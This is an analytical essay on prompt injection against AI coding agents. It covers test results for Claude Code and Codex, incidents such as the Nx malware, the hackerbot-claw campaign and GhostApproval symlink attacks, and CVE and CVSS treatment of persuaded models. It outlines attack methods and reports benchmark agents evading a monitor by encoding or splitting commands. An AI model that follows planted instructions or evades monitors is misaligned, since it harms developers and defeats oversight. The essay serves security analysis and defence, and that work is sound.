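### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to write 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance. An attack counted as successful if it caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

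The comparison product was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's Auto-review mode also replaces routine human approval with a model's judgement. Trajectory Labs tested both products with and without these safeguards.

| Product | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Without automatic review, the average success rate against Claude was 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models had therefore resisted almost every attack without the classifier's help, and auto mode had only about two left to stop to reach zero. These results are good evidence that the models resist attacks of this kind, but very weak evidence about how well the classifier works once a model has been persuaded.

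Codex left more attacks for Auto-review to stop. The percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks without it and 42 with it, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the comparison may already have been out of date. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to a web browser, so the tests left out any safeguards built into the two companies' browser extensions.

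A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, better shows what the classifier does on its own. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode caught them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

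The two failure rates probably can't be multiplied to estimate how many attacks succeed, because an attack that persuades the model is probably also better than average at getting past the classifier. Text that makes a theft look like routine maintenance, for example, could well mislead both. If the classifier missed 7% of the 0.09% of attacks that persuade the model, about one attack in 16,000 would succeed, but Anthropic itself warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work.

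### Two attacks that got through

In two published demonstrations, however, attacks succeeded. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute demonstrated that text planted in an open-source library could lead Claude Code in auto mode, and Codex in auto-review mode, to run an attacker's program during a security review. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that one attack got Opus 5 in auto mode to run his code in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack did so in three of five and four of five runs.

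AI Now's attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5 in Codex. The institute says it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so the result shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how reliable it is. Both this demonstration and the Trajectory Labs test used Sonnet 5, in versions of Claude Code only a few releases apart, so a newer model can't fully explain the different results.

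In some of AI Now's runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed that something about the program didn't fit and ran it anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI, who took this as a sign that more advanced models aren't necessarily safer. The runs seem to better support the narrower conclusion that a model can detect a warning sign without treating it as a reason to refuse.

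Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the run counts for Rehberger's attacks. Rehberger acknowledges that there were few runs, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The article also reports that the model refused one step, as Rehberger had planned for. The attack succeeded even though the refusal held. In a few runs, Claude later detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

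### Why both sets of results can be true

The true success rate could be above zero even if all 720 attempts failed, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.4%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. A higher true rate would probably have produced at least one success.

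However, the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A model that resists a scenario once will probably resist the same text again, so the other nine runs add less information than nine new scenarios would. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%.

The right figure is probably somewhere between these. The spread of GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes across scenarios could help narrow it down. If they came from nearly 42 different scenarios, the runs were close to independent, but if they all came from five scenarios that almost always worked, the right figure would be closer to 4%.

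Rehberger's samples are much smaller. Three successes in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. Even the bottom of that range is far above 4%, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference between his results and Anthropic's. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

Trajectory Labs measured the average result over a fixed set of attacks, so both upper bounds apply only to attacks like those in the set. The company had optimised those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models in the reported results. This fairly tests whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but someone targeting Opus 5 would develop the attack on Opus 5. Rehberger did target Opus 5, but his runs measured how reliably a finished attack worked and don't show how many ideas he had to discard first.

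His attack may belong to a different category. In an update on 30 August, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker set up the environment so that the model's reasonable choices caused the harm. The strict model in the two-model test would probably have made the same choices, so this exploit looks closer to model-independent than refusal-dependent. Testers can't estimate how often such an attack would work from a set of 72 prompt injections, however many times they run it.

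The 0% and 60 to 80% figures are therefore compatible. The 0% figure is a reasonable guide to what happens when a developer's agent encounters an injection that nobody tuned against its model. The 60 to 80% figure is more relevant when a skilled attacker targets a particular developer. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was not a security guarantee, a reply that matters for deciding what counts as a vulnerability.

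Both results also come from a product that keeps changing. Crosley notes that version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, released on 1 September, stopped automatically approving several kinds of action, including attempts to evade network restrictions, unless the environment marks them as expected. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

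An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with *k*, even when *p* is small.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 86.5% |
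| 4% | 33.5% | 98.3% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 173 attempts and an 86.5% chance within 500. The 720 consecutive failures against Claude Code don't rule out a rate that high, but 0.4% is the top of the range that the test allows, and the true rate could be far lower.

Anthropic has published figures for repeated attempts on earlier models. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) quotes its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives an attacker a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection in 100 attempts. The chance is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% in only ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, each would have about a 0.24% chance of success, which would look excellent in a test that tried each attack once.

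Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 0.4% of all possible wordings always work against a certain model and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 500 times has only a 0.4% chance of success, while one who tries 500 different random wordings has an 86.5% chance, even though the average success rate per attempt is the same.

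Attackers also learn from failures, as Reiner and Meged did, rather than choosing wordings at random. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. Attackers can also learn on a private copy of the tool, where the victim sees none of the failures.

Defenders can make repeated attempts less useful. An earlier refusal in the same conversation may make the next one firmer, as it seemed to for Claude Opus 4.6 in the TicketOracle tests. A website may ban the attacker's account, and the supplier may change the model during the attack. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks, which limits how many actions the classifier judges. The decision then passes to a developer, who will probably approve the action, based on Anthropic's own evidence.

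If an attacker sends one attack to 500 developers, the outcomes will vary with their projects and requests, but many of them will be running the same model. Wording that works against that model may therefore succeed on a large share of them at once, while if it fails, the attacker may gain little from having 500 targets instead of one.

Sometimes the agent makes the repeated attempts. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a benchmark from September 2026 with 50 tasks that each require an operation that a monitor forbids. No attacker was involved, and the agents knew about the monitor. Given three attempts, agents tried to get around it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. They encoded commands, split an operation across several tool calls, or retried until the monitor could no longer see the relevant context. A classifier may therefore have to catch several versions of the same action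 from one agent, and its miss rate on a single action will understate the risk.

### Malware that prompts the victim's own AI tools

In real incidents, it is often harder to tell whether a refusal mattered. Refusal played no part in the Amazon Q incident of July 2025. An attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. The code was supposed to start the Amazon Q agent on the developer's computer and tell it to delete local files and cloud resources. According to AWS, an error in the code stopped it from calling the agent successfully, so the model never received the request. The incident became CVE-2025-8217, and AWS removed the code in version 1.85.0.

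In August 2025, attackers published versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects, that ran a malicious script during installation. The script collected credentials and uploaded them to public repositories that it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and prompted it to search for files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or keys. According to later analyses, some agents carried out the search and others refused.

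A refusal here could shorten the attacker's list of files, but it couldn't protect the computer, because the script was already running with the developer's permissions and stole some credentials without a model's help. It could also have searched for the files with ordinary code. Using a model probably saved the attackers some work and kept a suspicious-looking search routine out of their script.

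Training a model to rank instructions by their source wouldn't help here either. The malware starts the agent just as the developer would, so its request reaches the model as a user instruction, and the model would have to refuse based on the content of the request.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In early 2026, attackers were also targeting agents in automated GitHub workflows. Microsoft (2026) says it began investigating Claude Code's GitHub Action after observing prompt injection attempts in public repositories. The best-documented campaign came from a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) described the campaign as an autonomous effort to run code and steal credentials.

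The account claimed to be a security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. If the claim is true, one Claude model was carrying out the attacks while others refused to help with them.

Reports of the campaign's size differ. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counts at least seven target repositories and says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four of them, and in another, at least six. Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, one of the targets, found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories in the attacker's activity log.

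Only some of these attacks involved a model on the victim's side. The table covers five targets described in enough detail to separate the model's role from everything else.

| Target | Where the attack was | Did a model refuse? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambient-code/platform | Project instructions for Claude Code | Yes, twice | Attack failed |
| DataDog/datadog-agent | Two GitHub issues read by Claude | Yes, twice | Attack failed |
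| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | File names that a workflow ran as commands | No model involved | Code ran, but repository rules limited the damage |
| avelino/awesome-go | A script that a workflow ran | No model involved | Attacker stole an access token |
| aquasecurity/trivy | A set-up step that a workflow ran | No model involved | Attacker took over the repository |

At ambient-code, the attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md in a pull request that Claude was going to review. The new version contained instructions to deface the project's README, commit the change and post a comment falsely approving the pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attempt, refused and warned the maintainers. The attacker then opened another pull request with similar instructions written to look like ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused again.

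Even if Claude had complied, the harness should have blocked the change to the README and the commit. Sharma explains that the workflow allowed Claude only a few GitHub commands, for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. It didn't permit Claude to write files or use Git. Pillar Security therefore gives this refusal too much credit by calling it the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution, although that description may fit the order of events.

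By contrast, only the refusal prevented the false approval comment, as far as the published settings show. Posting comments was on the list of permitted commands because Claude delivered its reviews that way. The comment would not have merged the pull request by itself, but a busy maintainer might have believed it.

At Datadog, the attacker's two issues targeted a workflow that used Claude to assign new issues to teams. The attacker asked Claude, for example, to label every open issue and to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude identified both issues as malicious and carried on with its job. The workflow had limited permissions, and Hamsen and colleagues say that a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or put code into the repository. The file change would also have achieved nothing, because the name the attacker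 wanted to add didn't belong to a valid user. The refusals therefore spared Datadog only some nuisance and perhaps a misleading message to one of its teams.

On the same day, the attacker ran code in another Datadog repository without persuading any model. A workflow inserted the names of changed files into a shell command, so a specially written file name became part of the command. Datadog's monitoring, which also uses language models, raised an alert within seconds of the first pull request. The attacker opened another one 18 minutes later and this time pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Repository rules prevented any change to the main branch.

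The worst damage also came from workflows that ran outsiders' code. At awesome-go, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours, of which the first four failed for technical reasons and the last two worked. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, a stolen token let the attacker make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension. Pillar Security reports that the extension started several AI coding agents in their most permissive modes and asked them to collect credentials, much as the Nx malware had done. A model's refusal could have mattered only on the computers of people who installed the extension.

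Across the campaign, Claude refused all four documented injections. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the four attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the injections' success rate would be about 53%, and they may not be independent, since they came from one attacker within two days. The two at Datadog openly told the model to disregard its instructions, which models have learned to recognise. Sonnet 4.6 refused both attempts at ambient-code, but AI Now later used better-disguised text to get it and other models to run an attacker's program.

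Published incidents may misrepresent refusals in other ways too. Claude's refusals at ambient-code were easy to find because it posted them in public comments. If a model complied with a well-disguised request, the record might look like ordinary work, and a victim who noticed might prefer not to publish the incident. But many refusals probably also go unreported, because a refused attack that causes no damage often isn't worth writing about.

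In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, reportedly hid an instruction in it telling coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected and stopped it, but other agents did not.

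## Does a successful jailbreak count as a vulnerability, and how severe is it?

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was not a security guarantee, implying that his attack had not exposed a defect. An attack that gets past a precaution harms the victim either way, but it exposes a defect only if the product was supposed to stop it. Suppliers disagree about which attacks their products are supposed to stop. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes much the same weakness in six coding tools. Amazon and Cursor issued CVEs for it, Google fixed it, and Anthropic rejected the report.

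Companies use CVEs to find which of their programs need updating, and many use the severity score to decide what to update first. It therefore matters whether persuading a model counts as exploiting a vulnerability and, if so, how the need for persuasion affects the severity score.

### Applying the definition to a persuaded model

Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to forge a doctor's note, which its developer trained it not to do. The jailbreak gives the user no access to anyone's data or systems. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, so this jailbreak doesn't count as one.

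A coding agent can do more damage. Suppose a developer has switched off approval prompts, and text planted in a repository persuades the agent to send the developer's keys to a stranger. This is a real loss of confidentiality, and most developers would say they have an implicit policy against strangers taking their keys. But the harness worked as documented, and CNAs should not normally attribute a vulnerability to the product when the cause is a well-documented, non-default setting that an authorised user chose, so the only remaining candidate for a vulnerability is the model's failure to refuse.

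Under the rule that best fits this failure, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Antivirus scanners are an example, since no scanner recognises every malicious file. A trained refusal seems to belong in the same category, although the rule doesn't mention models.

The rule has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in how a technique is implemented. A researcher could argue that the first exception applies to a model that complied with nearly every attack, but the rules don't specify how ineffective a technique must be. The second would cover a bug that made a harness skip its classifier for certain commands.

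Now suppose the developer had left approval prompts on, and the keys leaked because the harness parsed a command incorrectly and ran it without a prompt. This is a vulnerability under any interpretation, and it resembles the Claude Code flaws of 2025. The attacker needed both the injection and the bug, but CNAs should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, so the catalogue gets one entry, which describes the bug.

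Auto mode is harder to classify because it is now a default. CNAs may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently documented and widely known, but they should count one whose security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. Anthropic documents that auto mode guarantees nothing, but it is unclear how many of the developers who start in it have read that.

If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people at least have a name for the issue. These rules took effect in August 2026 and are not retroactive, so they are a better guide to future decisions than to whether the suppliers in Wiz's study followed the rules in force at the time.

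### The case against giving models CVEs

*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, reports that specialists in AI and vulnerabilities formed a CVE working group on AI in August 2024. The group suggested early on that a prompt injection would generally not qualify for a CVE if it only gets past a detector, but could qualify if it produces a familiar security weakness, such as exposure of personal data.

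By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE Program, the group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The discussion also raised the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. Jailbreaks show why this is needed, because the word "jailbreak" can mean the text an attacker sends, the model's tendency to obey it, or the damage that follows.

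NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the clearest argument for the group's view by comparing a jailbroken model to a database under SQL injection. The database executes the query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that let an attacker write part of it. Likewise, the jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile input.

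NVIDIA also asks whether a CVE identifier would help anyone. A CVE is useful when it identifies a specific flaw in a particular product that people can fix. If every model is susceptible to jailbreaks, an entry for one of them adds no new information. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. Users can identify and replace the poisoned file.

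NVIDIA releases models of its own, so it has an interest in keeping them out of the CVE catalogue. It also understates how much models differ. The TicketOracle tests showed that changing only the model could make the same website much safer, which the website's owner would want to know. A CVE would still be an awkward way to report this, because it normally names a fixed version, and further training can make a model refuse one wording of a jailbreak without affecting another that works just as well. Published test results for each model would be more informative.

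The CVE rules contain a test that could apply here. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if that functionality can be used securely; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. Suppliers and the working group catalogue flaws one tool at a time, which in effect assumes that a language model can be used securely. That assumption is reasonable for a calculator that no longer runs Python, but more doubtful for an agent that has to read strangers' text and run commands in the same session.

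None of this had produced a settled rule by the summer of 2026. On 30 July the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people registered, but the organisers had said they were not there to announce a policy. Participants talked mostly about the large number of reports that AI tools now generate. Survey respondents mentioned prompt attacks as a new risk and complained about reports that ignore a product's threat model, meaning its supplier's account of which attackers and situations it should withstand.

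### A category for prompt injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of security weakness. A CVE record, which describes an individual vulnerability, can cite a CWE number to show what kind of mistake caused it.

Prompt injection has had its own weakness number, CWE-1427, since 2024. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it that June, and an AI working group contributed feedback, according to the history reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre. MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse a user's input with the developer's directives.

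The weakness described in MITRE's *CWE-1427* lies in the product and how it constructs prompts, and a model that complies with an openly harmful request from its own user doesn't obviously have it. *CWE-1427* permits CVE Numbering Authorities to use the category for real vulnerabilities, and they do. In October 2026, GitLab, which makes software for managing code, published CVE-2026-96893. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) uses the category's name as the vulnerability's title and lists upgrading GitLab as the remedy.

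"Improper neutralization" is an odd name for a mistake that nobody knows how to avoid entirely, because the term comes from flaws such as SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. A companion category, CWE-1426, covers a mistake that is easier to avoid. It applies when a product uses a model whose output it can't directly control and, in MITRE's words, "does not validate or insufficiently validates the outputs".

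A search of the catalogue for CWE-1427 misses most of the main coding-agent cases. MITRE's record for the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, classes it as command injection, a category that long predates language models. OSV lists a similar category for CVE-2025-55284, the Claude Code flaw that let a model send files out. Both classifications describe the flaw in the harness, which the suppliers fixed, but they don't show that an attacker had to go through a model.

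### GhostApproval

The weakness that Wiz tested depends on symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that contains only the location of another file, and a program that writes to the link normally changes that other file. Attackers have abused this for decades. A malicious repository can contain a link that looks like an ordinary settings file but points to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that lists who may log in to the computer.

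In Wiz's scenario, the developer asks the agent to set up the project, and the project's instructions include updating the settings file. The model has little reason to refuse, because editing settings is a normal part of setup. The harness should then detect that the write's real destination is outside the project and either block the write or tell the developer. Each of the six tools failed in some version of this scenario.

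| Tool | What the developer saw | Supplier's response by 8 July 2026 | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request under the link's name | Fixed | Under consideration |
| Claude Code | A permission request under the link's name | Rejected | None |
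| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged | None |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged | None |

Wiz reports that Amazon Q's reasoning identified the link, but the tool wrote to it anyway. Wiz also reports that Claude Code's reasoning mentioned the real target, while the approval prompt named only the harmless-looking file. Wiz calls this a failure of informed consent because the developer approved an edit to one file and the tool changed another.

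Wiz's report attributes the same sentence of reasoning to Claude Code in one place and to Augment in another, so at least one attribution may be wrong. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, and Google was one of the suppliers whose response Wiz praised. Still, the published CVEs confirm that Amazon and Cursor had flaws in how they handled links.

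Cursor's CVE describes a somewhat different failure from Wiz's. In Wiz's account, the file was written outside the project after the developer clicked to accept a misleading edit. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), Cursor tried to work out where a link led, but if that failed, it used the original path and wrote the file without approval. An agent under an attacker's control could create a link and deliberately make that step fail, so it could write outside the project without the developer clicking anything.

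### Had the developer agreed to it?

Anthropic told Wiz in February 2026 that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". When starting Claude Code, the developer had confirmed that they trusted the directory, and they had then approved the edit. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that a supplier reads but does not treat as vulnerabilities.

A better argument for this than the one Anthropic gave is that a misleading link gives whoever wrote a trusted repository no new access. Once a developer trusts a repository, Claude Code runs the hooks defined in it, so its author can already run code on the machine without fooling the model or the developer. Anthropic promises protection at the trust dialog, and it has issued CVEs when something got past that dialog, as with CVE-2026-40068. If a supplier had to treat everything a trusted repository can do as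 a vulnerability, it could never finish fixing them, because many developers open a project to run its code.

The argument is weaker when the attacker controls only part of a repository. A maintainer would probably look hard at a stranger's contribution that added hooks, and less hard at one that seemed to add a settings file. The argument also doesn't explain why Claude Code asks for approval in a trusted folder. It asks because trusting a folder doesn't mean agreeing to every edit. A developer can't sensibly answer if the prompt shows the wrong file. The implicit policy is that the developer decides which files the agent changes, and the link let an attacker violate it. I think Wiz has the better case on the definition of a vulnerability.

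A vendor may assign a CVE to a flaw even if it works only after the user accepts a trust prompt. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers a second, related problem in Amazon Q, in which commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically when a developer opened the project. AWS assigned a CVE even though, as its bulletin says, the developer had to trust the project first. AWS could argue that trusting a folder shouldn't mean agreeing to run whatever is in it, and that assigning a CVE has little downside.

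Claude Code has a CVE for a similar trick. *CVE-2026-25724* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes how Claude Code versions before 2.1.7 checked deny rules against a link's name and not its destination, so a link could expose a file that the developer had put off limits. The entry came out on 6 February 2026, eight days before Wiz reported its finding to Anthropic. The difference is probably that a deny rule is an explicit policy, and Claude Code let the agent read a file that the policy forbade. Even so, the flaw scored only 2.3 out of 10 for severity.

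Anthropic also says it had dealt with the problem Wiz found before Wiz reported it. On 7 July it told Wiz that version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, had added a warning about links as hardening after an internal review. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* puts the change around the time Wiz published, which also contradicts Anthropic's date. Wiz and Anthropic agree that Claude Code now warns developers about such links, and they mainly disagree about whether the old behaviour deserved a CVE.

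Google had fixed Antigravity by late May and was still considering a CVE in July. A CVE can still help after a fix, because some companies block automatic updates and their staff may otherwise never hear that an old version is dangerous. A supplier can argue that the fix alone protects users, but this argument works best for a tool that updates itself everywhere. AWS says Amazon Q's language server normally updates itself, yet AWS still published a CVE and told customers with blocked updates what to install.

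### Who gets to decide

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, three weeks after Wiz published, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). If its scope includes its own products, Anthropic now gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE for Claude Code, as Amazon does for Amazon Q.

Callahan is more concerned with the number of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models can find in other people's software. The CVE Program has been planning for this too, and its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI companies assign CVEs for flaws they discover. They may not assign CVEs for a product whose supplier is itself a CNA, so an AI company could not use the trial to catalogue jailbreaks in the product of a rival that is a CNA.

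It is not unusual for a supplier to judge its own products. This is reasonable because the supplier knows what a feature was meant to prevent and can tell a broken check from a setting that worked as intended. But a supplier that writes its own threat model can also define it to exclude an embarrassing report.

If a supplier says a private flaw is not a vulnerability, a researcher who disagrees has to open a formal dispute. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to assign a CVE ID, a Root has to decide. The rules therefore give researchers some reason to publish before they argue, which is unfortunate when a flaw has no fix.

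A CVE can also be marked as disputed, with a tag and an explanation of the disagreement, as in LangChain's Gmail entry. At the Board's October meeting, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to settle such disputes, while others preferred to show both sides and let each reader decide. Showing both sides seems sensible in the Claude Code case, because a company that routinely opens unfamiliar repositories would want to know about the link, whatever it thought of Anthropic's threat model.

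### What the severity score measures

A CVSS base score combines how much damage an exploit does with how hard it is to carry out. Three of its difficulty measures could plausibly reflect the need to persuade the model.

Attack complexity is low if an attacker can expect the exploit to work repeatedly, and high if success depends on something outside the attacker's control. In CVSS version 4.0, high complexity means specifically that the attacker must get around a security measure built into the target.

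The Attack Requirements metric exists only in CVSS version 4.0. It records conditions in the target's set-up that must hold for the attack to work, such as two operations happening in a particular order. Version 3.1 counted these conditions towards attack complexity.

The user interaction metric in CVSS records whether an attack needs someone other than the attacker to do something. Version 3.1 allows only "none" or "required". Version 4.0 splits "required" into passive interaction, such as opening a page normally, and active interaction, such as dismissing a warning.

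A model's refusal fits most naturally under attack complexity, because it is a built-in measure that an attacker has to get around. Attack requirements could also apply, since an exploit may work only if the developer has chosen a particular model. The model's cooperation doesn't belong under user interaction, because the model isn't a user in this sense. The developer's request that starts the session might belong there, though.

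### The Copilot score, worked through

CVE-2025-53773 is a convenient example because CVSS version 3.1 uses a short formula, with a fixed weight for each part of the rating. The published rating describes a local attack that has low complexity, needs user interaction but no privileges, and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The damage comes to 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or about 5.87, where 0.56 is the weight for high damage of each kind. The ease of the attack is

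8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83,

where the weights after 8.22 stand for the local attack, low complexity, lack of privileges and user interaction, in that order. Together they make 7.71. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.8.

If persuading the model makes the attack complex, the weight for complexity falls from 0.77 to 0.44:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.05.

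The total is then 6.92, which rounds up to 7.0, the lowest score in the CVSS "high" range. A company that sorts its updates by label would therefore treat the flaw the same way under either reading.

A model's tendency to refuse can lower the score only from 7.8 to 7.0, because attack complexity has only two settings, low and high. A scorer who chose high complexity would arrive at 7.0 whether the model refused half of all attempts or 999 in 1,000. User interaction has nearly as much effect. If the scorer decided that a developer asking Copilot about a file was too ordinary to count as interaction, the score would rise from 7.8 to 8.4.

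The record also contains ratings that can change over time, including one for whether a working exploit exists. Microsoft marked the exploit "unproven", which together with the available fix reduces the score to 6.8, though the same record links to the researcher's published demonstration. Marking the exploit as demonstrated would raise the score only to 7.0. Still, this part of CVSS allows for things that change from month to month, as a model's refusals do, while the base score is supposed to describe what stays constant.

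### Is a refusal like memory randomisation?

Operating systems already use memory-layout randomisation to lower an attacker's odds of success. In many attacks on older kinds of software, the attacker needs to know where a piece of the program sits in memory. Randomisation moves that piece to a different place when the program starts, so the attacker has to guess. With 65,536 possible positions, a blind guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

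The CVSS 4.0 specification gives bypassing address space randomisation as an example of high attack complexity. A model's refusal looks similar, because it leaves the underlying bug in place but makes the exploit less likely to work. A CVE Numbering Authority also wouldn't normally issue a CVE just because someone got past a refusal. It therefore seems inconsistent to count randomisation towards attack complexity but not a refusal.

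The comparison breaks down because a successful jailbreak may be reusable on other computers. Randomisation gives each computer its own arrangement, so guessing one correctly doesn't help the attacker guess the next. (An attacker can also find a second bug that reveals the arrangement, but then has to use that bug on every target.) Wording that persuades a model may work on every computer running that model, so the attacker may need to find it only once. The resulting exploit may succeed most of the time, as Rehberger's did in his few runs.

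If an attacker guesses a randomised memory address wrongly, the program tends to crash, which a defender may notice. A model's refusal can also alert a developer if the model explains what it found, but an attacker can test prompts in private without alerting anyone. Engineers can calculate from the design of the randomisation how likely a guess is to succeed, but nobody can calculate how often a model will refuse an untested wording.

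These differences make a high complexity rating harder to justify when the attacker can phrase the request as routine work. Editing a settings file is routine work for Copilot, so Microsoft seems right to have rated the complexity low. The model often refused the variant with invisible instructions, but this doesn't change the rating, because an attacker would use the version that works.

CVE-2025-55284 is a better candidate for high attack complexity. The attack sent a file's contents to a stranger, and the model refused some versions of the request, so an attacker had to overcome that resistance. The published rating, 7.1 under CVSS 4.0, does not reflect this, since it lists low attack complexity, no attack requirements and passive user interaction. CVE-2025-58764, the parsing error, is also rated as having low complexity and no attack requirements, which is easier to defend if the command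 looked like a search.

### Scorers who disagree

Scorers usually choose low complexity, but they sometimes disagree about the same flaw. CVE-2026-26268 let an agent in Cursor change Git's settings and so run code outside its sandbox. GitHub, whose rating appears in AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), rated the complexity as high and said the attacker needed high privileges, which gives a score of 8.0 under the formula. The security company Intruder shows another rating, apparently from the US National Vulnerability Database, with low complexity, low privileges and a score of 9.9.

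Changing only the attack complexity in the second rating would lower it from 9.9 to 8.5, so the difference in complexity accounts for most of the gap. Neither rating comes with an explanation, and GitHub may have based its complexity rating on something other than the model. The privileges listed as required are also puzzling, since someone who plants text in a public project needs no account on the victim's computer. The scorers may have counted the agent's access as the attacker's.

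The scores of the two GhostApproval CVEs differ as well, though by less. The table sets them beside the older Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-55284. All three ratings use version 4.0 and give low complexity and no attack requirements:

| Flaw | Score | Where the attack comes from | User interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
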